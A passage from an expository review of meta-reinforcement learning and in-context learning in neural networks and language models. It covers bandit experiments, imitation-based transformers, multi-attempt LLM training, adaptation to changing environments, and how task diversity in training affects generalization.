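Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish model-free from model-based learners. A model-free learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each action has brought, while a model-based learner uses a model of where its actions lead to plan ahead. In the task, the agent chooses between two actions, each leading to place A or place B. The first action leads to A 75% of the time and to B otherwise, and the second does the reverse. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent has to learn which place is better.

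Suppose the agent takes the first action, happens to reach B, which is unlikely after that action, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat the first action because a reward followed it. A model-based learner switches to the second action, which leads to B more reliably. The network behaved like the model-based learner, even though a model-free algorithm trained its weights.

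Wang and colleagues doubted that their network was planning, although its behavior met the usual standard for planning in neuroscience. They point out that a model-free learner makes the same choices if it represents its situation suitably, and they suspected that their network worked this way. The chances of reaching A or B were the same in every episode, so training had time to build in a direct response that requires no planning, such as taking the second action after a reward in B. Behavior is more useful for ruling algorithms out than for identifying them, and Chen and colleagues used it to rule out exact Bayesian sampling in their bandit transformers.

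Two years later, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the brain contains a similar arrangement. In the standard theory, the chemical dopamine strengthens the connections between situations and rewarded actions. Wang and colleagues suggested that dopamine also trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns on its own through its patterns of activity. Their simulated network, with its weights fixed, reproduced several findings about the choices of monkeys and people.

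They also compared the speed of the two learning processes. The learning rate for the weights was 0.00005. The learning rates they estimated for the trained network were thousands of times higher, and rose when the payout rates became less stable, as people's do. The comparison is loose because the first rate scales changes to weights, while the second scales changes in the estimated value of an action.

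### Training on records of learners and experts

These early networks each handled one narrow family of tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team applied the same basic method to a far wider range in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). A program generated the tasks, each combining a simulated 3D world, a game and sometimes other players. Some tasks required experimentation, while others required using tools or dividing up the work. The world reset between attempts at a task but the agent kept its memory, as in the maze experiments of Duan and colleagues.

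The Adaptive Agent learned from rewards. Another option is to record good behavior and train a network to predict it. On the largest bandits, copying the Gittins strategy had worked better than reward-driven training. Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network to imitate the process of learning. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved its complete history on each one, from the first clumsy attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a long stretch of that history.

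The next action depends on how much the original algorithm had learned by then, so to predict it well, the transformer has to model how the algorithm's choices improve with experience. On a new task, the transformer's own actions and rewards become its input history. Run and Ding describe the result as imitation of the original algorithm's improvement, which now takes place in the context.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (Lee and colleagues, 2023) copies an expert instead of a learner. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it trains. Each example has three parts: a situation, a shuffled set of records from the same task, and the action an expert at that task would take in the situation. Each record contains an observation, the action that followed and the reward. The transformer learns to predict the expert's action. The records may come from poor play,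 but someone has to supply a good action for every example.

In a bandit problem, the expert knows the payout rates and always pulls the best arm. A transformer that predicts the expert's choices as well as possible therefore gives each arm the probability that it is the best one, given the records. Choosing arms with those probabilities is Thompson sampling. This agrees with what Ortega and colleagues derived for networks that learn from experts.

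The method therefore has the same limitation as Thompson sampling. In the eleven-armed bandit, no expert would pull the informative arm, so a perfectly trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer would give it a probability of zero. Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull that arm first because it trained on total reward. The transformer also depends on its records for everything specific to a new task, so they are an obvious target for an opponent.

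Polubarov and colleagues scaled this method up to a model of 928 million parameters. They trained it on more than 700 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings, and kept 46 other tasks for testing. They scored the model so that 0% matched random actions and 100% matched the expert. Given 2,500 steps of expert play on a new task, it scored 102% on driving, 100% on a set of standard control problems, 92% on heating and cooling, and 78% on managing the energy use of buildings. Without any expert play, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains and worse in the other two, which both involve handling objects with robot arms or hands.

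A model can score high on a new task without learning much during it. From the first episode, when it had little or no history to learn from, the model performed almost as well as the expert on its training tasks in four domains, so its weights must already have contained most of the skill. Two of those domains, driving and the standard control problems, are also where it scored highest on new tasks. If the new tasks there were close variants of the old ones, the model may have had little left to learn.

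Polubarov and colleagues also looked for signs of Bayesian sampling. They gave the model between 0 and 500 steps of expert play and found that it chose from a narrower range of actions when given more steps. A Bayesian sampler would do this, but so would almost any method that uses evidence sensibly. They acknowledge that the model's ability to explore on its own remains limited, as one would expect of a method that copies experts. The model also has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks that share the same sensors and controls, so it cannot take on tasks with a new set of sensors and controls.

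### Language models that train over several attempts

A language model can already learn from examples in its prompt, but without further training it often explores poorly. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to make up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. It then starts again from the same position, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. If $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards from the three attempts, training maximizes the average of

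$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the first attempt would count, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues generally used $\gamma = 0.6$, which gives the first attempt credit for any information that helps the later ones. They compared their method with several ordinary training methods on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Minesweeper and a simulated shopping website. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by their method and by the best of the ordinary methods.

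| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Multi-attempt | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Multi-attempt | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Shopping | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Shopping | Multi-attempt | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Models with ordinary training gained very little from a second or third attempt. Models with multi-attempt training gained a lot, but they succeeded less often on their first attempt in Minesweeper and shopping, so ordinary training was better on those two tasks for an agent that gets only one chance at each request. Both methods used the same number of practice attempts, but multi-attempt training took about twice as long.

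What the model learns between attempts depends on the task. In Minesweeper, it can remember where it hit a mine. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible, so improvement has to come from better plans. In both games, the model did at least as well when its context held only its written reflections, without the full record of its earlier attempts. In Minesweeper, removing the full record raised success within three attempts from 74.4% to 80.5%. Much of what this agent carries from one attempt to the next is therefore in plain language, which developers can read far more easily than the activations of an LSTM.

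Jiang and colleagues also trained models on four kinds of household task in a text-based simulation and tested them on two others. Multi-attempt training raised the success rate from 58% to 81% on tasks that involved cooling an object and from 36% to 50% on tasks with two objects. The test tasks are fairly close to the training tasks, one of which involved heating an object.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used test tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on three rounds each of rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on mazes and on Mastermind, where the player works out a hidden sequence. In the third round of the mazes, the original model succeeded 22% of the time, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning 45%, and one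 with multi-round training 55%. The third-round figures for Mastermind were 27%, 21% and 59%, respectively.

Neither test game was used in this training, but Mastermind has much in common with Wordle, which was. In both, the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The mazes are less like any of the training games, and there multi-round training beat ordinary training by 10 percentage points, compared with 38 in Mastermind. Ordinary training accounted for most of the increase in exploration. After failing in the first round, the original model visited an average of 1.6 new states in the second, compared with 4.1 for the model with ordinary training and 4.7 for the one with multi-round training.

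Larger models gained more from the method, mainly in the third round. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model, on average across the two test games. But to compare model sizes, Lin and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the highest third-round success on the test games, which makes the results look better than if they had chosen a checkpoint in advance. The limited context window also restricted them to three rounds per game, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would keep improving over dozens of rounds.

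Agents with frozen weights can also improve by using an external memory that developers have given them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that stores verdicts on its work and later corrections in such a memory. With it, the language model Mistral Large succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed collection of documents. People designed the procedure for storing and retrieving experience, so the result is not evidence that outer training produces a learning algorithm. For an operator, though, the practical consequences are similar to those of an in-context learner.

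*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared learning in context with updating the weights, using Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in five different orders. Learning in context gave the largest gain of any single method. As the agents gained experience, they looked up less information, but they also often failed to inspect the current task or verify their work. Adding reinforcement learning, which updated the weights, helped restore these checks. Skipping them saves time while an agent's experience still applies, but makes the agent less likely to notice when the task has changed.

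## Predictors and agents facing unannounced changes

A learner that has learned which of two arms pays better still has to notice if the other arm overtakes it. Wang and colleagues tested this with restless bandits, whose payout rates change partway through an episode. The two arms' rates always summed to one, and they jumped often in some of the 100-pull episodes and rarely in others. The network had to infer which arm was currently better, and how soon that might change, from only its own choices and rewards.

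The main difficulty is how much weight to give the latest reward. A standard model of animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, keeps an estimate $V$ of an arm's value and updates it after each reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly old rewards fade from the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest reward makes up half of the estimate, and a reward from five updates earlier makes up less than 2%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the figures are 10% and about 6%. Higher rates suit episodes with more frequent jumps.

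The trained network had lower regret than a learner using a learning rate of 0.5, the best fixed rate across this mix of episodes. The network also beat UCB and Thompson sampling, but neither was a strong baseline here. Standard UCB is designed for payout rates that never change. The version of Thompson sampling in the comparison was designed for payout rates that drift in small steps at the same pace in every episode, but these rates jumped, at two different paces.

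To test whether the network adjusted its learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices in blocks of ten episodes of the same type. Models with a separate learning rate for each block fit the choices better than models with a single rate, and the fitted rates were higher in the volatile episodes. The same analysis correctly showed no such difference for the fixed-rate learner. Allowing for occasional choices unrelated to the estimated values further improved the fit to the network, so its algorithm was probably not exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

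The network therefore adapted faster when the payout rates were less stable, but it may not have estimated their volatility. A Bayesian learner with a fixed assumption about switches could produce the same pattern. For example, the coin learner that assumes a 0.1 chance of a switch at each step barely changes its prediction when ten ones are followed by another one. After ten ones and a zero, another one moves its prediction from 0.48 to 0.75. This learner reacts more strongly when it is uncertain, which happens more often in a volatile stream. The check with the fixed-rate learner does not rule this out, because that learner reacts equally strongly at all times. Both levels of volatility also occurred in training, so the experiment does not show how the network would respond to a third, much higher level.

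### Binary streams with an exact yardstick

The restless bandit had no exact optimum to compare with, so it is unclear how much better the network could have done. Genewein and colleagues used a prediction problem with exact Bayesian answers. Each stream is a string of ones and zeros divided into segments. Within a segment, every symbol has the same probability of being a "1", called the segment's bias. At each switching point, a new segment begins with a new bias, and the predictor sees only the symbols. The distribution of biases favors extreme values, so about 41% of segments have a bias below 0.1 or above 0.9.

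For a single segment, the exact method is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. After $n$ symbols, it predicts a "1" with probability (number of ones + ½) / ($n$ + 1). Three ones in four symbols, for example, give 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. The KT estimator counts all earlier symbols equally, so it adjusts slowly once the bias changes. The researchers also used a KT Oracle, which receives the switching points and resets its counts at each one. Its regret comes only from having to learn each new bias.

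Partition Tree Weighting, or PTW, works without this information. It assumes that a stream has a switching point exactly in the middle with probability one half. If it does, each half has a switching point in its own middle with probability one half, and so on down to single symbols. If $P_d(x)$ is the probability that PTW gives to a stretch $x$ of length $2^d$, and $x'$ and $x''$ are its two halves, then

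$$P_d(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KT}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{d-1}(x')\,P_{d-1}(x'').$$

The first term covers the case where one bias applies throughout, and the second covers a switch in the middle. The KT estimator gives the sequence 1100 a probability of about 0.023 as a single segment. PTW gives each half, 11 and 00, a probability of 0.3125, and the product is about 0.098. After these four symbols, the probability of a switch in the middle has risen from 50% to 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.023), or about 81%.

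The second exact method, LIN, covers every possible set of switching points and makes a switch less likely the longer the current segment has lasted. After $k$ steps, the chance that the segment ends is $1/(2k)$. The two methods can therefore make quite different predictions from the same data. For a stream of 256 symbols, PTW starts with a 50% chance of a switch after symbol 128. Under LIN, a segment that has lasted 128 steps has about a 0.4% chance of ending then.

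Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network on streams of 256 symbols: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a version of each with an added stack (a memory that returns the most recently stored item first), and a transformer. They trained each kind from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new streams. The measure was regret in log loss, compared with a predictor that knows every switching point and every bias. They repeated this for four patterns of switching, with these results:

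| Pattern of switches in training and testing | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of equal length | KT Oracle | Networks quite reliably learned when switches would come and matched the oracle |
| PTW's assumptions | PTW, which is optimal here | The best run of each kind was near-optimal, except that the plain recurrent network was slightly worse |
| LIN's assumptions | LIN, which is optimal here | Every run of every kind matched LIN almost exactly |
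| Segments of random length | LIN, which is strong but not optimal here | Networks beat LIN |

In the first row, the networks didn't need to detect switches because they could learn the timetable. If every segment lasts 20 steps, for example, a network can start afresh at step 21. In the second and third rows, the networks had to infer switches from the symbols, and the exact methods for this are elaborate. The last row matters most in practice, because the researchers knew of no exact method for it. Developers who can generate realistic training sequences may be able to train a good predictor even when nobody can derive the best one.

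The "near-optimal" results are for the best of ten runs. Typical runs on PTW streams varied more between designs.

### How the learned expectations carry over

Genewein and colleagues then tested the networks trained on PTW and LIN streams on segments of random length. Networks trained on LIN streams did about as well as LIN itself. Those trained on PTW streams were slightly more robust than PTW, and the designs that had matched PTW most closely seemed to be the least robust. A likely explanation is that PTW relies heavily on switches falling at particular positions, so a network that has learned those positions only roughly has predictions that worsen less when switches come elsewhere. The comparison covered five designs, so the pattern is only suggestive, but a developer who picks the network with the lowest loss on familiar streams may be picking the one that performs worst on unfamiliar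 ones.

They also took networks trained on 256-symbol streams and tested them on PTW streams of up to 4,096 symbols. The networks fell further behind PTW as the streams got longer, but their predictions remained reasonable. The LSTMs, with and without a stack, degraded least. In one example, a 512-symbol stream with no switches, the LSTM lost the most ground around step 128, where switches had been most likely in training, and again around step 384. The transformer predicted poorly from step 256 onward, where its training streams had ended.

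This test both lengthens the streams from 256 steps to 512 and moves the most likely switching point from step 128 to step 256. When a switch came at step 256, the networks gave it a lower probability than PTW did. In streams without switches, every network except the transformer predicted better than PTW at that step.

A deployed network could learn a similar timetable by accident. If developers split their training data into sequences that all start on a Monday, a network may learn to expect the weekend change a fixed number of steps after each memory reset. It would then predict worse if operators reset its memory on a Thursday or stopped resetting it.

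In all these streams, only the frequency of ones changes, and it changes abruptly. Genewein and colleagues are optimistic that the results extend to richer data, but they call this speculative. Richer data can make switches easier to spot, since a single frame from a video game often reveals which game is running. But the exact optimum is unavailable for such data, so researchers can't tell how far a network falls short of it.

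### Dynamic regret and a theorem for transformers

For an agent that acts, the usual measure of success under change is dynamic regret. It compares each choice with the best option at that moment:

$$R^{\mathrm{dyn}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^*_t - \mu_{a_t,t}\right),$$

where $\mu^*_t$ is the average payoff of the best arm at step $t$ and $\mu_{a_t,t}$ that of the chosen one. Suppose two arms pay 0.8 and 0.3 on average and swap after 50 of 100 pulls. An agent that always pulls the left arm does as well as anyone who sticks to a single arm, so a comparison with the best fixed choice shows no regret at all. Its dynamic regret is 25, because it pulls the worse arm 50 times and loses 0.5 each time.

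Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer can achieve nearly the lowest possible dynamic regret. Let $J$ be the number of stretches between changes and $\Delta$ the total size of the changes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\}.$$

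With four stretches in 10,000 rounds, the first expression is 200, or 0.02 per round. With four stretches in a million rounds, it is 0.002 per round, because the loss from adapting to each change is spread over more rounds. But if the rule keeps changing every 2,500 rounds, the per-round value stays at 0.02 however long the agent runs. The bound therefore does not guarantee that an agent will eventually stop losing reward in an environment that keeps changing.

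The proof shows that a transformer can imitate an existing algorithm called MASTER. MASTER runs copies of an ordinary bandit method on several timescales, so some copies use only recent data. At any moment, the scheduled copy with the shortest timescale chooses the action. MASTER discards its history and restarts if rewards fall well below its predictions. It also restarts if a copy earns clearly more than earlier predictions allowed, since some option must then have improved. Chen and colleagues constructed transformer weights that approximately implement MASTER's time windows and restarts. They then bounded the extra error that arises when a transformer learns to imitate good choices from a finite number of examples.

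The theorem has demanding conditions. It assumes that a transformer can closely approximate the underlying bandit method, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may seem a strong assumption, and that training finds the best-fitting weights. The number of training runs must grow at least as fast as $T^3 \log T$, and the permitted approximation error shrinks as $1/T^3$. For $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, ignoring constants, this requires several billion training runs and, in the proof's construction, layers about ten trillion units wide. Chen and colleagues write that modern language models readily meet the requirements on model size and data, but no existing network has layers close to that wide. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a far smaller transformer might still do well.

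The experiments used a transformer with 16 layers. In each round it chose among ten options, each described by 32 numbers, and the payoff was a sum of those numbers with hidden weights, plus noise. In the first test, rewards normally lay between 0 and 1, the only range used in training, but rose to between 3 and 4 during two periods of about 50 rounds. The transformer performed about as well as the standard algorithms or better, with and without MASTER. However, if the increase left the ranking of the options unchanged, as it appears to have done, the transformer only needed to keep making the same choices.

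In a second, harder test, the researchers multiplied every reward by $\cos(2\pi b t)$, a factor that swings between 1 and −1. Whenever it turns negative, the best option becomes the worst. They trained on cycles of 200, 100, 67 and 50 rounds and tested on cycles of 56 and 40. The transformer beat all the algorithms compared on the 56-round cycle, which lies within the trained range, but did not beat all of them on the 40-round cycle, which is faster than any in training. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because the training data covered too few fast-changing environments.

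Every stream in this test also began at the same point of its cycle. A network that identified the cycle length could therefore predict each reversal from the round number, just as Genewein and colleagues' networks learned when equal-length segments would change. MASTER has no built-in information about the cycle and can detect a change only from the rewards. The transformer's advantage on the 56-round cycle is therefore better evidence that it had learned about cycles than that it could detect unexpected changes.

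### Evidence that goes stale and becomes useful again

MASTER throws away its history when it restarts, which is a good strategy if the old conditions never return. But a shop's sales records from December are a poor guide to March and a good guide to the following December. Run and Ding treat this as a question of context validity. A piece of context $c$ is valid if using it leads to better decisions under present conditions than ignoring it. They define its value at time $t$, in slightly simplified notation, as

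$$\nu_t(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_t(C_t) - Q_t(C_t \setminus \{c\})\,\right],$$

where $Q_t(C)$ is the future reward the agent can expect if it acts on the context $C$. The value is negative when a record misleads the agent. It can turn positive again later, although the record itself has not changed.

By this definition, neither a record's age, nor its similarity to the present situation, nor the reward it once brought determines whether the agent should use it. After a change in what earns reward, the most successful old episodes can be the most harmful, particularly for a model trained to imitate success. A longer memory gives the agent more evidence but can also leave it with more outdated evidence after a change. A very short memory avoids this problem but forces the agent to relearn a rule from scratch each time it returns.

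Average reward can hide these differences. For example, two agents could each run for 200 steps, with a change after step 100. The first earns 0.9 per step before the change and 0.3 after it, and never recovers. The second earns 0.65 per step before the change, drops to 0.15 for 20 steps, and then returns to 0.65. Both average 0.6. Over the next 100 steps, if nothing else changes, the first will earn 30 and the second 65. Run and Ding therefore want researchers to report the whole curve: performance before the change, the drop just after it, the time to recover, and performance when an old rule returns. They define recovery time as the number of steps until average reward over a short window reaches a chosen fraction of what an agent with full knowledge would earn.

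A second objection to averages is that an average over many simulated runs can look good even if some runs go badly and never recover. An operator usually has one system with one history, and an early failure can affect the evidence available for every later decision.

Run and Ding propose a paired test that directly measures the harm from outdated evidence. The researcher trains an agent, freezes its weights, lets it gather experience under one rule, and then switches to another rule. The agent then faces the same decision with three contexts: no records, only records from the new rule, and those records plus successful ones from the old rule. The difference in performance between the last two is the agent's sensitivity to stale context. A third phase, in which the old rule returns, shows whether the agent has forgotten too much. Without that phase, an agent that uses only its last few observations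 could pass the test.

The paired test would be especially useful for agents that store summaries. In two games, Jiang and colleagues' language agents did at least as well with only their written reflections as with the full record of earlier attempts, but the rules of those games stayed the same. Run and Ding warn that a written lesson can still sound fluent and authoritative after it has become wrong. A summary may also leave out the odd result that would have revealed the change.

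Numerical summaries can have a similar weakness. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that carry a few vectors from one round to the next to record what they have learned. On a task of combining several experts' forecasts, these transformers had lower regret than otherwise identical ones that stored their state as words from a fixed vocabulary. They also beat two large language models that kept written notes. The algorithm they tracked, multiplicative weights, lowers an expert's weight each time that expert does badly. In its plain form it never discounts old losses, so an expert with a long good record keeps most of its weight for some time after it stops being reliable. This makes the algorithm as slow to adjust as the learner that assumes a fixed coin. Low regret compared with the best single expert is therefore weak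 evidence that a system will recover after a change.

### Changes unlike those in training

In all these experiments, the networks did best when the changes resembled those in training. The optimality results cover switches at new times, but not a new process for generating the switches. Under a new process, performance depends on how the network happens to generalize. Chen and colleagues' transformer lost its advantage on the 40-round cycle, which was not far outside the trained range.

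The bandit experiments changed payoffs and the binary streams changed how often a symbol appeared, but none of these experiments changed what an action does. Run and Ding list many other things that can change, including the effects of actions, the meaning of sensor readings and the reliability of whoever supplied the demonstrations. If a software update swaps two commands, an agent with the right plan may still carry out the wrong steps, because every record in its context uses the old meanings. A network that has learned to track changing payoffs has had no training on this kind of change.

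Some studies of "lifelong" in-context learning test a different kind of change. Xu, Li and Ren (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer variant to estimate, from its experience so far, how likely each action is to be the best one. With its weights frozen, the agent samples actions from that estimate and becomes more certain as it gathers experience. It significantly outperformed standard meta-reinforcement learning methods when the test tasks came from a shifted distribution, with both frequent and rare rewards. This is good evidence about unfamiliar tasks, but the shift occurred between training and testing. An agent that learns an unfamiliar task well from a fresh start may still be slow to adapt when the rule of a familiar task changes halfway through.

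Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025) argue in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* that in-context agents rely so heavily on the records in their context that shifts between training and testing degrade their performance, particularly when they work offline. An offline agent learns from existing records instead of gathering its own, so it cannot test whether an old record still holds.

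More variety in training might help if it is the right kind. *OmniRL* (2025) trains agents at large scale in randomized worlds, which gives them practice at figuring out unfamiliar ones. Run and Ding suggest adapting such worlds so that one replaces another during a single run while the old history stays in the context. They recommend checking each training set for cases where useful context becomes invalid, and checking whether training then rewards the agent for changing its behavior. A data set can cover thousands of tasks and still fail this check if every training sequence follows a single rule from start to finish.

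Direct tests of recovery are starting to appear. Run and Ding point to 2025 work on continual in-context reinforcement learning, and to a small study by Rentschler and Roberts from the same year that reports adaptation to changing conditions in a grid world. They regard the grid-world study as a useful proof of concept but say the field still lacks a shared standard for reporting such results. A claim that an agent "handles non-stationarity" may therefore refer to changes it practiced thousands of times, or to changes that were clearly announced.

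Operators can protect a trained predictor against unfamiliar switches by running PTW alongside it. PTW has a known worst-case bound on its regret, which trained networks lack. The two sets of predictions can be combined by Bayes' rule, starting with equal weights. The total log loss will then exceed that of the better predictor by at most one bit, as with any equal mixture of two predictors. An agent that acts is harder to protect because it sees only the rewards of the options it chooses. To find out whether a backup strategy would do better, it has to use some of its choices to try that strategy.

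## Experiments that vary the training tasks

A network trained on two coins can reach the best possible score by recognizing which coin it has, but it will fail on a third. Training on more tasks eventually produces a network that can learn new ones, but the theory does not specify how many tasks are needed. To find out, researchers have trained copies of the same network on different numbers of tasks and tested each copy on tasks it had not been trained on.

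### From recognizing tasks to learning them

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by a matrix of random numbers, which destroys the layout of the picture, and shuffled the ten labels, so that a 3 might be labeled 7. A transformer received a series of these scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one.

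With few training tasks, the transformer did well on those tasks from the first image and did not improve with further examples. With more tasks, it improved as it saw examples, but only on tasks from training, because it was using the examples to identify the task. With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on new ones. After 99 examples, it labeled 74% of newly scrambled digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It also labeled 62% of scrambled pictures of clothing correctly, although it had trained only on digits. Ordinary gradient descent, which updated a network's weights after each of the 99 examples, reached 70% on the digits and 51% on the clothing. Neither method did well on small color photographs, where the transformer reached 19% and gradient descent 15%.

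Variety helped only if the transformer was also large enough. Kirsch and colleagues compared the transformer with a plain classifier that saw one image at a time, without labeled examples. Larger classifiers could store more tasks, roughly in proportion to their size, but none could handle a new task. Among networks that saw examples, the amount of memory available for the sequence predicted performance better than the number of weights did. An LSTM, which has to compress the whole sequence into its hidden state, got only 25% of the digits right.

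*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used a problem whose best possible answers can be calculated exactly, which nobody can do for scrambled images. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. Each example had eight inputs, $x$, and a target, $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. The transformer had to predict the next target from up to 15 earlier examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of lists in advance and trained the transformer only on those.

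The best strategy for the training tasks is to compare the examples with every stored list $w^{(i)}$ and average the lists according to how well they fit:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{memorizing}} = \sum_i p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best strategy for all possible lists is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that needs no stored tasks. With the inputs collected in a matrix $X$ and $I$ the identity matrix,

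$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

A case where $w$ is a single number shows the difference. Suppose training used only $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the new task has $w = 0.2$, and every example happens to be $x = 1$, $y = 0.2$. With a noise variance of 0.25, as in the experiments, ridge regression estimates $w$ at 0.16 after one example and 0.19 after four. The memorizing predictor's estimate moves further from the true value with more examples, from 0.66 after one to almost 1 after four, because 1 is the nearest task it has stored.

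With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor, so it did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and with tens of thousands of tasks it was close to optimal on lists it had never seen. The memorizing predictor would still have had a lower training loss. The transformer could handle new tasks because training had not reached the optimum that the theory describes.

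Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data moved the transformer toward memorizing and made it worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, the extra data brought it closer to ridge regression. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096. Doubling the length of the hidden lists roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially with length.

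### What sets the threshold

Other kinds of task have given much lower thresholds. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer learned to recognize which chain had produced a sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. With more chains, it learned to estimate the probabilities from the current sequence, which also works for new chains.

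The threshold of 94 depends on how quickly the network learns to memorize the chains and how quickly it learns a general method. Close to the threshold, some runs learned the general method early and others still had not learned it after 50,000 steps, though the runs differed only in their random starting weights. When Gibson and colleagues slowed down only the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorizing easier by telling the network which chain its input came from, the threshold rose tenfold, even though the chains were as varied as before.

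In most of these experiments, adding tasks also leaves less data for each one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two effects. The transformer moved away from recall when a growing number of less common tasks shared a fixed tenth of the training data. When each of those tasks kept the same share of the data, recall persisted at every number tested, up to 256. The move away from recall also depended on network width, occurring at about 32 tasks in the narrowest network and about 390 in one 16 times as wide.

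The number of tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how often each one appears and how much the network can store. But scarce data per task probably does not fully explain the loss of recall. In the standard run with 32,768 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer saw about 4,000 sequences per task, and quadrupling that number did not restore recall.

Simplified mathematical models reproduce the contrast between training on few tasks and training on many. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two types of learner. In both, training on more tasks narrows the performance gap between training tasks and new ones. One type becomes less accurate on the training tasks, while the other mainly improves on new ones.

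### Bursts and long tails

Language models learn in context even though nobody gives them a list of tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which properties of ordinary data might produce this ability. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight labeled images, followed by one for the network to label. In most experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels.

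Some sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character in the final image had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could also find the label in the context. Words in a text cluster in a similar way, since a rare name that appears once will often appear again soon. To see which method the transformer had learned, Chan and colleagues tested it on characters it had never seen, with labels assigned at random in each sequence so that it could find them only in the context.

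A higher proportion of bursty sequences led to more learning from context and less recall. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Learning from context also increased when each character had several possible labels, with one used consistently within a sequence. More surprisingly, it increased when the training data included 20 different drawings of each character instead of one. The extra drawings make the problem harder, but they hinder memorizing more than they hinder learning from context.

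In most of these experiments, a transformer that was good at one method was poor at the other. The exception came when some characters were much more common than others, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law:

$$p(\text{character of rank } k) \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the transformer recalled the labels of the ten most common characters and also learned new ones from context. For this experiment, Chan and colleagues used 12,800 characters, including rotated and mirrored versions of the originals. At this value of $\alpha$, the most common character makes up about 10% of the data and the 10,000th about 0.001%, so memorizing the label is worthwhile for the first but almost useless for the other. When the distribution was much more uneven, the transformer could no longer learn from context.

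Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never did better than chance at learning the new characters. The recurrent networks of Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues did learn in context, but their training constantly introduced new tasks. These results suggest that architecture matters more when the data allow a network to memorize instead of learning in context.

### In-context learning that fades

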